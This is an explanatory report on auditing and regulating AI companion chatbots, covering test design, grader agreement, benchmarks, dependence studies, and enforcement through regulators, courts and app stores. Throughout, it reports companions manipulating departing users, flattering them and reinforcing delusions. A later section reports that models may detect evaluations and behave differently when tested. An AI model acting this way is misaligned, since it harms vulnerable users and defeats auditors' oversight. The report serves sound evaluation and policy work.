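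Broader concepts are much harder to define. Agarwal and colleagues had an expert score three specifications of digital empathy from 1 to 5. One came from a single prompt to OpenAI's o3 model, one came from a group of AI agents, and one restated a taxonomy published in 2025. The single prompt's version did best overall, with 3 for drawing fine distinctions and 4 for clarity. The agents' version scored 4 and 1, and the published taxonomy scored 1 and 2. These scores are one person's opinions, but they suggest that a code will be easier to audit if it forbids particular acts than if it requires "appropriate empathy".

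Next, the auditor writes scenarios in which users say goodbye. The farewells should range from "gtg" to "I'm deleting this app", and some should sound suicidal. Without the suicidal ones, a chatbot that let everyone go without a word would get full marks, even though it never checked on anyone's safety.

Test scenarios also need to include earlier conversation. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared how four models replied to equally personal messages from simulated users after different earlier conversations. The replies differed, particularly in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view. These differences depended mainly on how much the user had already confided, and most were still detectable, though smaller, after four turns of lighter conversation. A short, standalone test conversation may therefore reveal little about how an app treats someone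 who has spent the evening discussing her divorce.

The auditor should collect replies from the app itself. Most researchers use the API, which lets a program send messages straight to the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that behaviour differed greatly between the API and the ordinary chat interface. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that consumer apps were not generally safer than the API, apart from displaying banners with sources of help. If the auditor tests the app, there is no need to guess which finding applies. The auditor also needs several replies to each scenario, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time.

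### Who should grade the replies

Two people should grade each reply separately, without knowing which product it came from. Their raw agreement can be misleading when forbidden replies are rare. Suppose each grader marks 5 replies out of 100 as manipulative, but they have only 2 of those replies in common. They agree on 94 replies, which sounds impressive until one works out that they would have agreed on about 90 by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

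κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The auditor should find out why the graders disagreed about six replies, rewrite the definition, and have the graders grade a new batch.

Human grading is slow, so many recent tests use language models as graders. One way to check such a grader is to compare it with the people who received the replies. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025), in *SENSE-7*, collected 695 conversations between chatbots and 109 employees of a large technology company, who used them for real tasks and problems over about four weeks. After each conversation, the employees rated every reply on seven qualities, such as whether the chatbot understood their feelings, took account of their circumstances and remembered what they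 had told it. (This is the taxonomy that Agarwal and colleagues' expert marked down.)

GPT-4o then graded 672 of the conversations on a five-level scale and chose the same level as the user 48.7% of the time. This is only slightly better than answering "very good" every time, which would have matched the user in 46.7% of cases because users chose that rating so often.

Model graders may be generous too. Roshanaei, Rezapour and Seif El-Nasr (2025), in *Talk, Listen, Connect*, asked GPT-4o and more than 2,500 people how much empathy they felt for the tellers of personal stories. The model's ratings averaged 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for the people's, and varied less. This is only indirect evidence about grading chatbots, because the stories came from humans. Both studies also used a model that is now old. Still, an auditor should check that a grader is not simply rewarding a warm tone.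 The grader should fail "Of course, get some rest. I'll be here counting the minutes", which is warm but breaks the rule on goodbyes, and pass "Bye", which is curt but keeps it.

Some researchers check their graders against human judgment. Transluce used human labelling as one of its checks, and clinicians took part in the validation study for *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026). Kwok and colleagues used a panel of three models from different developers. This reduces the effect of any one model's biases, but not of a bias all three share.

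Users' ratings can't replace the auditor's definition. SENSE-7 measures whether people felt understood, and one of its examples of good behaviour is "I really care about your well-being and want you to feel better". A code that forbids an AI from claiming to have feelings would forbid that sentence. But the ratings reveal failures that a checklist would miss. One participant wrote about the guilt of suing their own sister, and the chatbot replied that it was unable to help and recommended a mental health professional or someone they trusted. That reply would count as a correct referral on a checklist, but the participant described it as a cry for help met with "I can't help you".

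### How many farewells are enough

Suppose the auditor collects 300 farewells and finds none manipulative. If the app's true rate of manipulative replies is p, the chance of getting n clean replies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce such a clean run at least 5% of the time is the solution to:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean replies, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. The true rate might be zero, but the test can't show that. If users say a million goodbyes a day, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 manipulative replies. To be confident that there are fewer than 100 a day, the auditor would need about 30,000 clean replies. In De Freitas and colleagues' audit of farewells, Flourish was the app with no manipulative replies. Its sample was 200, so its true rate could have been as high as 1.5%.

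The calculation assumes that the replies are independent and that the scenarios resemble real farewells. Three hundred replies to ten farewells are weaker evidence than one reply to each of 300 different farewells. The calculation also assumes that the graders catch every manipulative reply. If they miss a fifth of them, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

Testers should set the pass mark before the test, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result. A rule of "no failures in 300" is rather unreliable. An app that manipulates one departing user in a thousand would fail about a quarter of the time, while an app that manipulates five in a thousand would pass more than a fifth of the time. A larger sample would distinguish better between the two apps.

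Retakes are a bigger problem. An app with a true rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of passing, but the chance rises to about 40% if its maker can take the test ten times and publish the best result. A code should make companies report every attempt.

The acceptable failure rate should also depend on the harm. A rate of 1% might be tolerable at first for goodbyes that drag on, but it would be far too high for replies that help someone prepare for suicide. Testing for a much lower rate requires many thousands of conversations.

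### What the existing benchmarks measure

Auditors can take some of their scenarios from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests that anyone can run on different models. Several benchmarks now cover parts of a code of conduct.

In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) drew on 53 Reddit posts in which people described their relationships with AI. They identified behaviours such as naming the AI, grieving, or preferring it to people, and had three language models write 368 messages showing these behaviours. The messages invite the tested model to act as a companion. Another model, Qwen-3, then checks the replies for traits that reinforce companionship (flattery, human-like claims, keeping the user talking, and presenting the AI as better than people) and traits that maintain boundaries, such as suggesting human support or declining a human role.

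Four models tested in 2025 all reinforced companionship more than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users expressed love or friendship, but it set few boundaries with users who disclosed a vulnerability such as anxiety or grief. OpenAI's o3-mini set more boundaries with those users. A single total score would hide these differences in how models respond to vulnerable users, whom a code most needs to protect.

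However, INTIMA's labels don't quite match a code's rules. A follow-up question can count as a tactic for keeping the user talking, even when the model needs the answer to give help the user asked for. Longer replies also tend to show more traits of every kind, so a model that writes long replies can look worse than one that writes short ones. And because each model gave only one reply to each message, INTIMA can't detect whether a companion sets a boundary and then drops it a few days later.

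Kwok and colleagues combined INTIMA with two other benchmarks. AnthroBench tests for claims to be a person and attempts to build a relationship, while ELEPHANT measures flattery and undue agreement when people ask for advice. Grading every reply in a developing conversation with all three is closer to what a companion app's auditor needs. They also compared models with human supporters and found that, for several behaviours, the two differed most clearly when users stepped back from confiding. Developers would be unlikely to test those moments, since most safety tests concentrate on when a user reveals something serious.

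Transluce ran the largest independent test, with more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. It graded 14 behaviours that it had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how people talk to their chatbots, which made the simulations more realistic. The newest models almost never endorsed suicide, but they reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model. The range for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 was 69% to 82%. The newest models' remaining failures often came when a model treated a dangerous request as a practical task, such as helping with a farewell note.

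Developers also run their own tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced one called "Emotional Reliance", which uses language models to grade whether ChatGPT's replies break the company's policy on unhealthy dependence or attachment. Because OpenAI writes the policy, runs the test and chooses the grader, a good score shows only that the model meets OpenAI's own standard, which might be stricter or laxer than that of a code of conduct.

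OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts. The benchmark covers emergencies and everyday subjects, such as a difficult relationship. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two models, lists tests in which simulated users try to provoke bad replies.

| Measure | Closest rule in a code | What it misses |
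|---|---|---|
| SENSE-7 | Respond to what the user needs | Whether a reply that felt empathic was honest or did any good |
| INTIMA | Do not isolate users or encourage reliance | Anything that develops after the first reply |
| AnthroBench | Never claim to feel | Attachment to a system that makes no such claim |
| ELEPHANT | Do not agree merely to please | Pressure that doesn't involve flattery, such as guilt |
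| Transluce's evaluation | Respond safely in a crisis | Slow harm to users who are not in crisis |
| OpenAI's Emotional Reliance test | Do not encourage emotional reliance | Whether users become reliant |

### Why dependence needs studies over time

An auditor can't tell from a system's replies alone whether a user has become dependent on it, because dependence is a change in the user. The replies can show that a companion chatbot told a man he needed nobody else. But it takes months to find out whether he then stopped seeing his friends, and the auditor would need a comparison group to tell whether the chatbot was the cause.

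*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this kind. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice). They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

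By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and socialising less, even after allowing for how they had started. But they chose how long to talk, and something else in their lives could have caused both the longer use and the loneliness. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day and the maximum was under 28, so the trial is weak evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

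The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are better evidence of cause. For the same amount of use, people with the expressive voice reported less dependence than people who typed, and people assigned personal topics reported less than people who chose their own. An auditor reading the transcripts would probably have predicted the opposite. But the expressive voice also led people to use the system for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, and comparing people with equal use leaves out any harm the voice did by increasing use. The advantages of voice also faded among heavier users.

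*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same trial to argue that people often come to rely on AI by accident. For example, someone might ask for help with a tense email, complain about the colleague who provoked it, and get a sympathetic reply. If the experience is good, they may turn to the AI first next time, and each such choice makes the next one easier. About 3% of conversations with ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support.

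Before and after the 28 days, participants reported whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. In the group assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. In the group that chose its own topics, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed in the group assigned non-personal topics. Because participants were randomly assigned to these groups, it is plausible that the conversations themselves caused the shift, but the same conclusion can't be drawn about the overall fall in loneliness.

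The trial supports the second half of the argument better than the first. People who discuss personal matters every day because researchers told them to are not doing so by accident, so the free-choice group is the fairer test. A stated preference may also have little effect on whom people call when they are upset.

The two papers' measures also conflict. The group with personal topics moved furthest towards preferring AI, yet it reported less emotional dependence than the free-choice group. One questionnaire measured whether people needed the chatbot and felt distress without it, and the other measured whom they would choose to talk to. A company could pass a dependence test that used the first measure and fail one that used the second. A code has to name its measure, and if the worry is that AI displaces human relationships, the code should count contact with friends and family directly.

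Shi, Fang and colleagues want regulators to examine how users change over time instead of looking at single sessions. They want chatbots to tell users when a conversation has moved from a task to emotional support. They would also require large platforms to publish independent audits of whether heavy use is associated with loneliness or less human contact. These audits would be useful, but they would have the same weakness as Fang and colleagues' figures on heavy use.

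An operator could get stronger evidence by experimenting with one feature at a time. It could randomly assign adult volunteers to have the companion's memory on or off for six months, and pay another group not to use the app. Every month it would ask everyone how often they had seen friends and whether they had tried and failed to use the app less. The operator should end the experiment early if one group is clearly doing worse.

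### How a good result can mislead

Average scores can hide how a system's behaviour changes during a conversation. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that conversations with nearly identical overall levels of a behaviour could develop very differently from turn to turn. A companion that flatters a user at first and then becomes more candid may get the same average as one that starts out candid and ends up agreeing with everything. The shift towards agreement is much more dangerous for someone who is developing a delusion. Auditors should report how scores change from the beginning to the end of long conversations.

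Test results also go out of date. OpenAI says that its update of 3 October 2025 reduced undesired replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, so a test from September no longer described the current product. An update can make behaviour worse just as quickly, as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did when it made the model flatter users. A certificate should name the version and date of the test, and should lapse when the operator changes the model, its instructions or its memory. Automated tests make retesting affordable, since the auditor can rerun the same scenarios overnight and have people check only a sample.

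Transluce released its transcripts, simulated users and grading rules, which lets other researchers check its work. But a developer could also train a model on this material, deliberately or not, and the model may then score better on the test without doing any better with real users. An auditor could publish the method and some of the scenarios, and keep the rest secret until after the next test.

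The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. This evidence doesn't concern farewells, and a model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave better in it. But a conversation is easy to recognise as a test when the user describes a tragedy in perfect paragraphs and then says goodbye on the eighth message. If the model has learned that such conversations are graded, 300 farewells without a violation may show only how it behaves with auditors. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added a warning about its alignment tests that also applies here: the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

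More realistic scenarios help, but the best check is to compare the test results with real conversations. This needn't be very intrusive for the rule on goodbyes, because a reviewer can usually judge the reply from the last two messages. The operator could sample conversations at random from users who have agreed to it, remove names, and let the auditor grade the endings. If the test found no manipulative replies in 300 and the real sample contained 15, the auditor should fail the app and discard the test.

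## Enforcing the rules

An auditor who finds that a companion app sends messages pleading with users to stay when they try to leave can publish the result, but the company may carry on as before. To stop the practice, a rule has to name who must comply, describe an act that outsiders can observe, and set the threshold at which the act becomes a breach. Someone must also have a duty to keep the evidence, someone must have the power to act on it, and a breach must lead to a sanction.

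### Rewriting a vague rule

The rule "Do not foster unhealthy attachment" meets none of these six conditions. The table shows one way to rewrite it for companion apps, using illustrative figures.

| Condition | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|
| Duty-holder | The operator of the app |
| Observable act | The companion says that a user's absence hurts it, or discourages the user from seeing other people |
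| Threshold | One reply in 1,000, in tests that an outside auditor designs |
| Evidence | The operator keeps the transcripts, product version and result of every test, including failed ones, for three years |
| Enforcer | The attorney general of the state where the user lives |
| Sanction | 30 days to correct the fault, then a penalty for each user who received such a message |

An operator could show with 95% confidence that its failure rate was below the threshold by collecting about 3,000 replies without a failure. The new rule is much narrower than the old one, because a user can become unhealthily attached to a companion that is merely kind and always available. A drafter could keep the old sentence in the code's introduction to help people interpret the specific rules.

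Some critics would rather ban whole products. In *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, a collection of letters in Issues in Science and Technology, the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy calls for a federal ban on emotionally immersive companions for minors, arguing that developers wrongly assume they can always fix harms later. Such a ban would be fairly easy to enforce because nobody would have to measure attachment, but minors would lose whatever help the products give. Another letter proposes that minors choose a chatbot's role, such as tutor, at the start of a conversation, after which the role would be locked. An inspector could then check the chatbot's replies against the chosen role.

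### Who can act

| Route | Who acts | Main powers | Financial penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection in the EU | National authorities | Order changes or stop the use of data | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Consumer protection in the EU | National authorities | Order a company to stop a practice | Varies; in cases that several countries pursue together, the maximum must be at least 4% of turnover there |
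| Consumer protection in the US | FTC | Demand documents, sue, obtain binding orders | Usually none for a first breach; more than $50,000 per violation of an order |
| State law in the US | Attorneys general | Sue to stop a practice and recover profits | Up to $25,000 per violation under New York's new law |
| Private lawsuits | Injured users or their families | Seek damages and court orders | Under California's SB 243, actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
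| Certification | The certifier | Refuse or withdraw a certificate | None |
| Procurement | The organisation buying the chatbot | Withhold payment or end the contract | Whatever the contract sets |
| App stores | Mainly Apple and Google | Reject, re-rate or remove an app | None, though removal can cost a company most of its new customers |

#### Data-protection authorities

Italy's case against Replika is the clearest example of a regulator punishing an AI companion company. The data-protection authority, the Garante, opened the case on its own initiative after press reports and preliminary checks. It blocked the app in February 2023 and fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million in April 2025.

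The Garante's *AI*, a press release of 19 May 2025, reports that when the authority blocked the app, Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data and its privacy policy was inadequate. Luka also had no way of checking ages, although it claimed to exclude minors, and the age checks it added later were still deficient. The authority ordered Luka to comply with the GDPR and opened a separate inquiry into how it had trained the underlying model. An appeal against the decision was pending when the authority announced the fine.

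According to *AI*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, Luka breached articles on lawfulness, transparency, data minimisation and data protection by design, among others. To reach these findings, the authority did not have to decide whether Replika's displays of affection had harmed anyone. This made the case easier to prove, but a companion company with a valid legal basis, a clear privacy policy and good age checks could still make its users feel just as guilty for leaving.

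Large fines may also fail on appeal. OpenAI asked the Court of Rome (2026) to annul a fine that the same authority had imposed in November 2024. The court cancelled the €15 million fine in March 2026, according to Beeble, a technology vendor's blog. In January, the court had overturned the authority's decision against the broadcaster Rai. Legance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority has mandatory time limits* (2026) explains that, under this ruling, the authority must meet binding deadlines for imposing sanctions. A regulator therefore needs evidence it can obtain quickly, which is another reason for a code to require operators to keep test records.

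#### Consumer agencies and broken promises

The FTC treats broken public promises as deceptive, so a company that breaks a voluntary commitment can face a legal case. Suppose a company advertises that its companion app never tries to keep users talking after they say goodbye. An investigator says goodbye 300 times, and in 40 of its replies the app pleads with them to stay. The FTC could argue that the promise would mislead a reasonable user and that it matters to people choosing an app. It wouldn't need to show that pleading is illegal in itself.

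The FTC has already used this approach against BetterHelp, an online counselling service. BetterHelp had promised to keep its users' health information private but shared some of it with Facebook and other companies for advertising. In 2023 the FTC ordered it to pay $7.8 million and banned it from sharing health data for advertising.

Companies should make realistic public commitments, because a language model will occasionally break almost any rule. A careful company can keep a promise such as "We test every version with 3,000 farewells and publish the failures."

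In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, ordering seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they make money from engagement, test for harm and enforce age limits. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. The FTC can publish a report on the answers or bring cases later, but the inquiry doesn't require any company to change its product.

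Outside groups can also send the FTC evidence and ask it to act. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) mentions a 67-page complaint about AI companions. Such complaints can save investigators a lot of work, but the FTC can ignore them.

The FTC's more recent investigation is broader. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Investigation Into OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies* (2026), officials confirmed on 30 September 2026 that they were investigating possible unfair or deceptive acts. Subpoenas followed in October, but CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links them to the risks of advanced models in general, so they are weak evidence that the FTC intends to police simulated affection.

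#### State attorneys general

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), or S9051B, lets the attorney general sue a company that has broken the law or is about to. A court can order the company to give up its profits, pay damages, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. A company can't use its terms of service to escape liability, and its affiliates may have to pay if they arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying. The attorney general must also run a website for complaints.

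The statute sets a maximum of $25,000 per violation without defining a violation. If an app told 1,000 children in New York that it missed them, the maximum would be $25 million if each child counted and $25,000 if the whole feature counted once. The law forbids providing unsafe features to "a covered user", which suggests counting at least each child, but a court may have to decide. Any code with financial penalties should define the unit. (New York's earlier companion law, which protects adults too, sets penalties of up to $15,000 a day.)

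Colorado has tried to settle more of the details before its chatbot law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its attorney general published proposed rules on 11 August 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), a statement of the rules' purpose, summarises what they cover:

- **Rule 9** covers how operators estimate ages, and when the state will conclude that an operator willfully disregarded clear evidence that a user was a minor.
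- **Rule 10** covers disclosure, and allows for improvements based on testing whether users remain aware that they are talking to an AI.
- **Rule 11** limits rewards for engagement by minors. It also requires reasonable measures against replies that simulate emotional dependence or isolation from real-world support.
- **Rule 12** uses the beliefs of a reasonable user to distinguish a chatbot that falsely presents itself as a licensed professional from one playing a fictional doctor.
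- **Rule 13** covers the annual report to the state, which must include the operator's protocols for suicide and self-harm.

Rule 11 concerns what a reply simulates, so an inspector can look for a breach in a transcript. The EU's proposal would require the inspector to predict dependence. Rule 10 is also promising because a company that tested users' awareness might find that they ignore its notices.

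The annual report could be the most useful part of the law. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the law lets the attorney general require additional metrics on whether safeguards work. For example, if every operator had to report the share of crisis messages it missed, the state could first investigate the operators with the highest shares.

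As introduced in the Colorado General Assembly, the bill made each breach a deceptive trade practice with a civil penalty of $1,000. The total would be trivial for a large company if the state proved only a few violations, but it could add up over thousands of users.

The state published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. Failing that, it asked for a chance to correct faults before facing penalties and for rules that distinguish systemic or uncorrected breaches from isolated errors. That distinction makes sense for language models, which produce occasional bad replies even after careful training.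 But the right to correct a fault should apply only once, or a company could wait for a complaint before fixing anything.

The attorneys general have also intervened in the bankruptcy of Character.AI, whose maker filed in October 2026. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), 40 of them asked for protections in any sale and warned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors. The company's records include private conversations about mental health and relationships, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the service had more than 20 million monthly users. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that by November, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data.

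A drafter can prepare for a company's bankruptcy by including a public promise never to sell conversations. When a bankrupt American company's privacy policy forbids selling personal data, bankruptcy law restricts the sale and normally requires an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court, so the promise can still have some force. A code should also require any buyer to accept the company's existing safety commitments.

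#### Private lawsuits

California's SB 243 lets people who have suffered an actual injury from a violation sue without waiting for a regulator. They can recover damages and legal fees, and the minimum of $1,000 per violation makes smaller cases worth bringing. Someone whose chatbot failed to disclose that it was an AI may still struggle to show that the omission injured them.

New York's legislators also considered allowing private suits. The Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier version, which allowed both private suits and punitive damages, would create "unquantifiable litigation risk". The version the legislature passed leaves enforcement to the attorney general. This protects companies from weak claims, but a family can't sue under the new law itself, even if the attorney general has other priorities.

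Families have also sued under ordinary liability law. The best-known case, from 2024, alleged that Character.AI's chatbots drew a boy into an exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts before he killed himself. Mills counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with families in several states, without disclosing the terms. The settlements ended the cases sooner than trials would have, but left open whether the chatbots legally caused the deaths.

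A standard such as IEEE 7014.1 could help in the next case. In a negligence claim, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and lawyers often use industry standards to show which precautions experts considered sensible and practical. Suppose a man becomes dependent on an AI companion and harms himself after months of long nightly conversations. His lawyers could point out that the standard recommends looking for early signs of dependence and steering distressed users towards human help. An expert witness could then explain what these precautions would have involved and cost.

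The standard would not decide the case. The company could reply that the text is only a recommendation, gives no threshold for dependence, and came out in June 2026, after much of the conduct in question. A company that had followed the standard could cite it in its defence, but that defence might also fail. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losing two barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios. By the same reasoning, a court could find a whole industry's treatment of lonely users careless.

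#### Certification, procurement and app stores

A certifier can examine a product before anyone gets hurt and can understand the technology better than most courts. But companies usually pay for their own certification and can choose a lenient certifier. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. A code should require certifiers to publish failures and let a regulator repeat a sample of their tests.

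Procurement can work faster, because a school or hospital can put a rule in its next contract. The contract could name the product's permitted role, give the buyer's auditor access to test records, and let the buyer stop paying if the product fails. Most people who use companion apps choose them privately, so this approach mainly protects pupils, patients and employees. It can also help others if a supplier finds it cheaper to maintain one safer version than two.

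Apple and Google can affect private users more directly by removing apps or raising their age ratings. But *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that xAI's Grok app was rated suitable for 12-year-olds when it introduced a companion that pushed sexually explicit role-play. The app stores also take a share of many subscriptions, so they have a financial interest in popular companions. A code could ask the stores to publish what they tested before approving an app and why they removed one.

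### When enforcement takes a companion away

A rule may also harm the people it protects. Ahead of China's new rules, several large Chinese providers restricted or retired AI companions, while others adjusted their services and continued. Yuan and colleagues described the reaction in their September study of RedNote users.

Some users moved to other services, and some rebuilt their companion on their own equipment, which required skills and hardware that many people lack. Users also shared instructions for preserving companions, asked outsiders to respect other people's attachments, and argued about who was responsible. Some took the survival of other services as a sign that the withdrawals had been unnecessary. Others replied that those services might have had different functions or better safeguards.

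The study provides good evidence that the losses distressed some of the people the new rules were supposed to protect. It doesn't show that the rules caused each withdrawal, and Yuan and colleagues treat users' explanations as interpretations.

Replika removed erotic role-play after the Italian authority acted against the company in February 2023, and some users mourned the loss. Knox and colleagues list vulnerability to a product's closure among the harmful traits of AI companions, though their account of its causes and effects is largely speculative.

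Regulators can reduce this harm by ordering companies to change a specific behaviour. A company could stop its companion from claiming to be hurt by a user's absence without deleting the companion's memory or changing how it jokes. If the whole service has to close, the order could require the company to notify users and give them a copy of their data, as China's rules do. A chatbot that is encouraging children to harm themselves should be shut down immediately, but the operator can still direct its users to other support.

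### Free speech

In the United States, companies may argue that chatbot rules violate the First Amendment. New York's law is an obvious target because it restricts flattery, opinions and emotional appeals, which are all lawful when they come from a person. Courts apply a very strict standard to laws that single out speech for its content. Under that standard, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors in 2011.

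Courts haven't decided whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. In May 2025, the federal judge in the 2024 case against Character.AI declined to hold, at that early stage, that they do. The judge let product-liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The case settled before an appeals court could rule on the question.

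Drafters can reduce the risk by regulating commercial conduct and design. A state can prohibit false advertising, and it can probably defend limits on notifications, data use and paid rewards more easily than a list of forbidden sentences. A voluntary code also helps, because when the FTC enforces a company's public promise, it holds the company to its own words instead of telling it what its chatbot may say. That advantage disappears if the state forces companies to make the promise.

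Lawsuits can delay a law before a court decides whether it is valid. In April 2026, xAI sued over an earlier version of Colorado's separate law on automated decisions, and Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement is suspended. A company that has put the same rules in its contracts would still have to follow them.

### Age checks

Rules that protect only minors require operators to work out who is a minor. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado and Georgia require operators to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age, though Georgia limits the duty according to the risk of access to sexually explicit features. Popular AI points out that adults in New York may have to prove their age to use the restricted features. This could expose them to data breaches or discourage them from discussing private problems.

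New York's statute includes provisions meant to limit the burden of age checks. Unless other regulations apply, an operator can accept a user's word that she is a minor but not that she is an adult. The operator must offer more than one method of checking, including one that either doesn't depend on a government document or lets the user remain anonymous to the operator. It must also delete the information immediately and use it only for the age check, unless another law requires otherwise.

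These protections don't prevent mistakes. If software that estimates age from a face misclassifies 5% of adults as minors, 50,000 of every million adults will have to try another method or accept the restricted version. Free-speech law may not protect them from this burden. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, but that ruling may not extend to friendly chatbots, which are very different from pornography.

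A code can reduce the need for age checks by protecting users of all ages. An operator doesn't need to know a user's age to stop its AI companion from making her feel guilty for leaving. The operator could keep age checks for features that adults may reasonably want and children should not have, such as sexual role-play, and give everyone who doesn't use those features the same version.

### Conversations that outsiders can't inspect

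Companion conversations are private, so a regulator may not learn about a harmful pattern until a user or a family complains. Even a complete transcript may not show what caused the pattern. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examined the code and instructions of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants. The projects used similar mechanisms to remember users, wake up on a timer and send messages, but the companions more often stored guesses about the user and treated the relationship as a reason to make contact.

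An investigator would need more than the transcript to tell how a companion handles a user's request. If a user asks her companion not to message her at night, one system may block the messages in code, while another gives the request to the model as a note, and the model may later make an exception if she seems lonely enough. The conversation in which she asked could look the same in both. Feng and colleagues studied only open-source systems and didn't run them, so their work doesn't show how often commercial companions behave like this.

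Operators should therefore have to keep a copy of the instructions, settings and relevant code for each version, and provide them when a regulator lawfully demands them. California's coming rules for children will help because they require documented risk assessments, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*. A code can also penalise missing evidence. The Colorado Department of Law's (2026) proposed rules for automated decisions, such as those on loans and jobs, treat a company as non-compliant if it can't explain how its system materially influenced a decision. Under a similar rule, an AI companion company would be in breach if it couldn't explain why its product messaged a child at midnight.

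### Regulators with limited staff

No regulator can supervise every chatbot. In the letter accompanying its October draft, Colorado's Department of Law said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw complains that this statement doesn't bind the state and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around. Advocates of strict enforcement also worry about the statement, because a company may cause serious dependence without intending to.

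Cooperation helps, as the 40 attorneys general showed by acting together in the Character.AI case. Private lawsuits can supplement public enforcement, though they usually come after someone has been hurt. Regulators can use annual reports and complaint websites to decide what to investigate, if they have time to read them.

A small office could start with breaches that are easy to prove. An investigator can install an app, create an adult account, say goodbye in several ways and record the notifications that arrive over the next week. The investigator could also check whether the app's advertisements match what it does, which would take little longer. If the app fails these checks, the office can demand the company's test records and assign its few specialists to that case.
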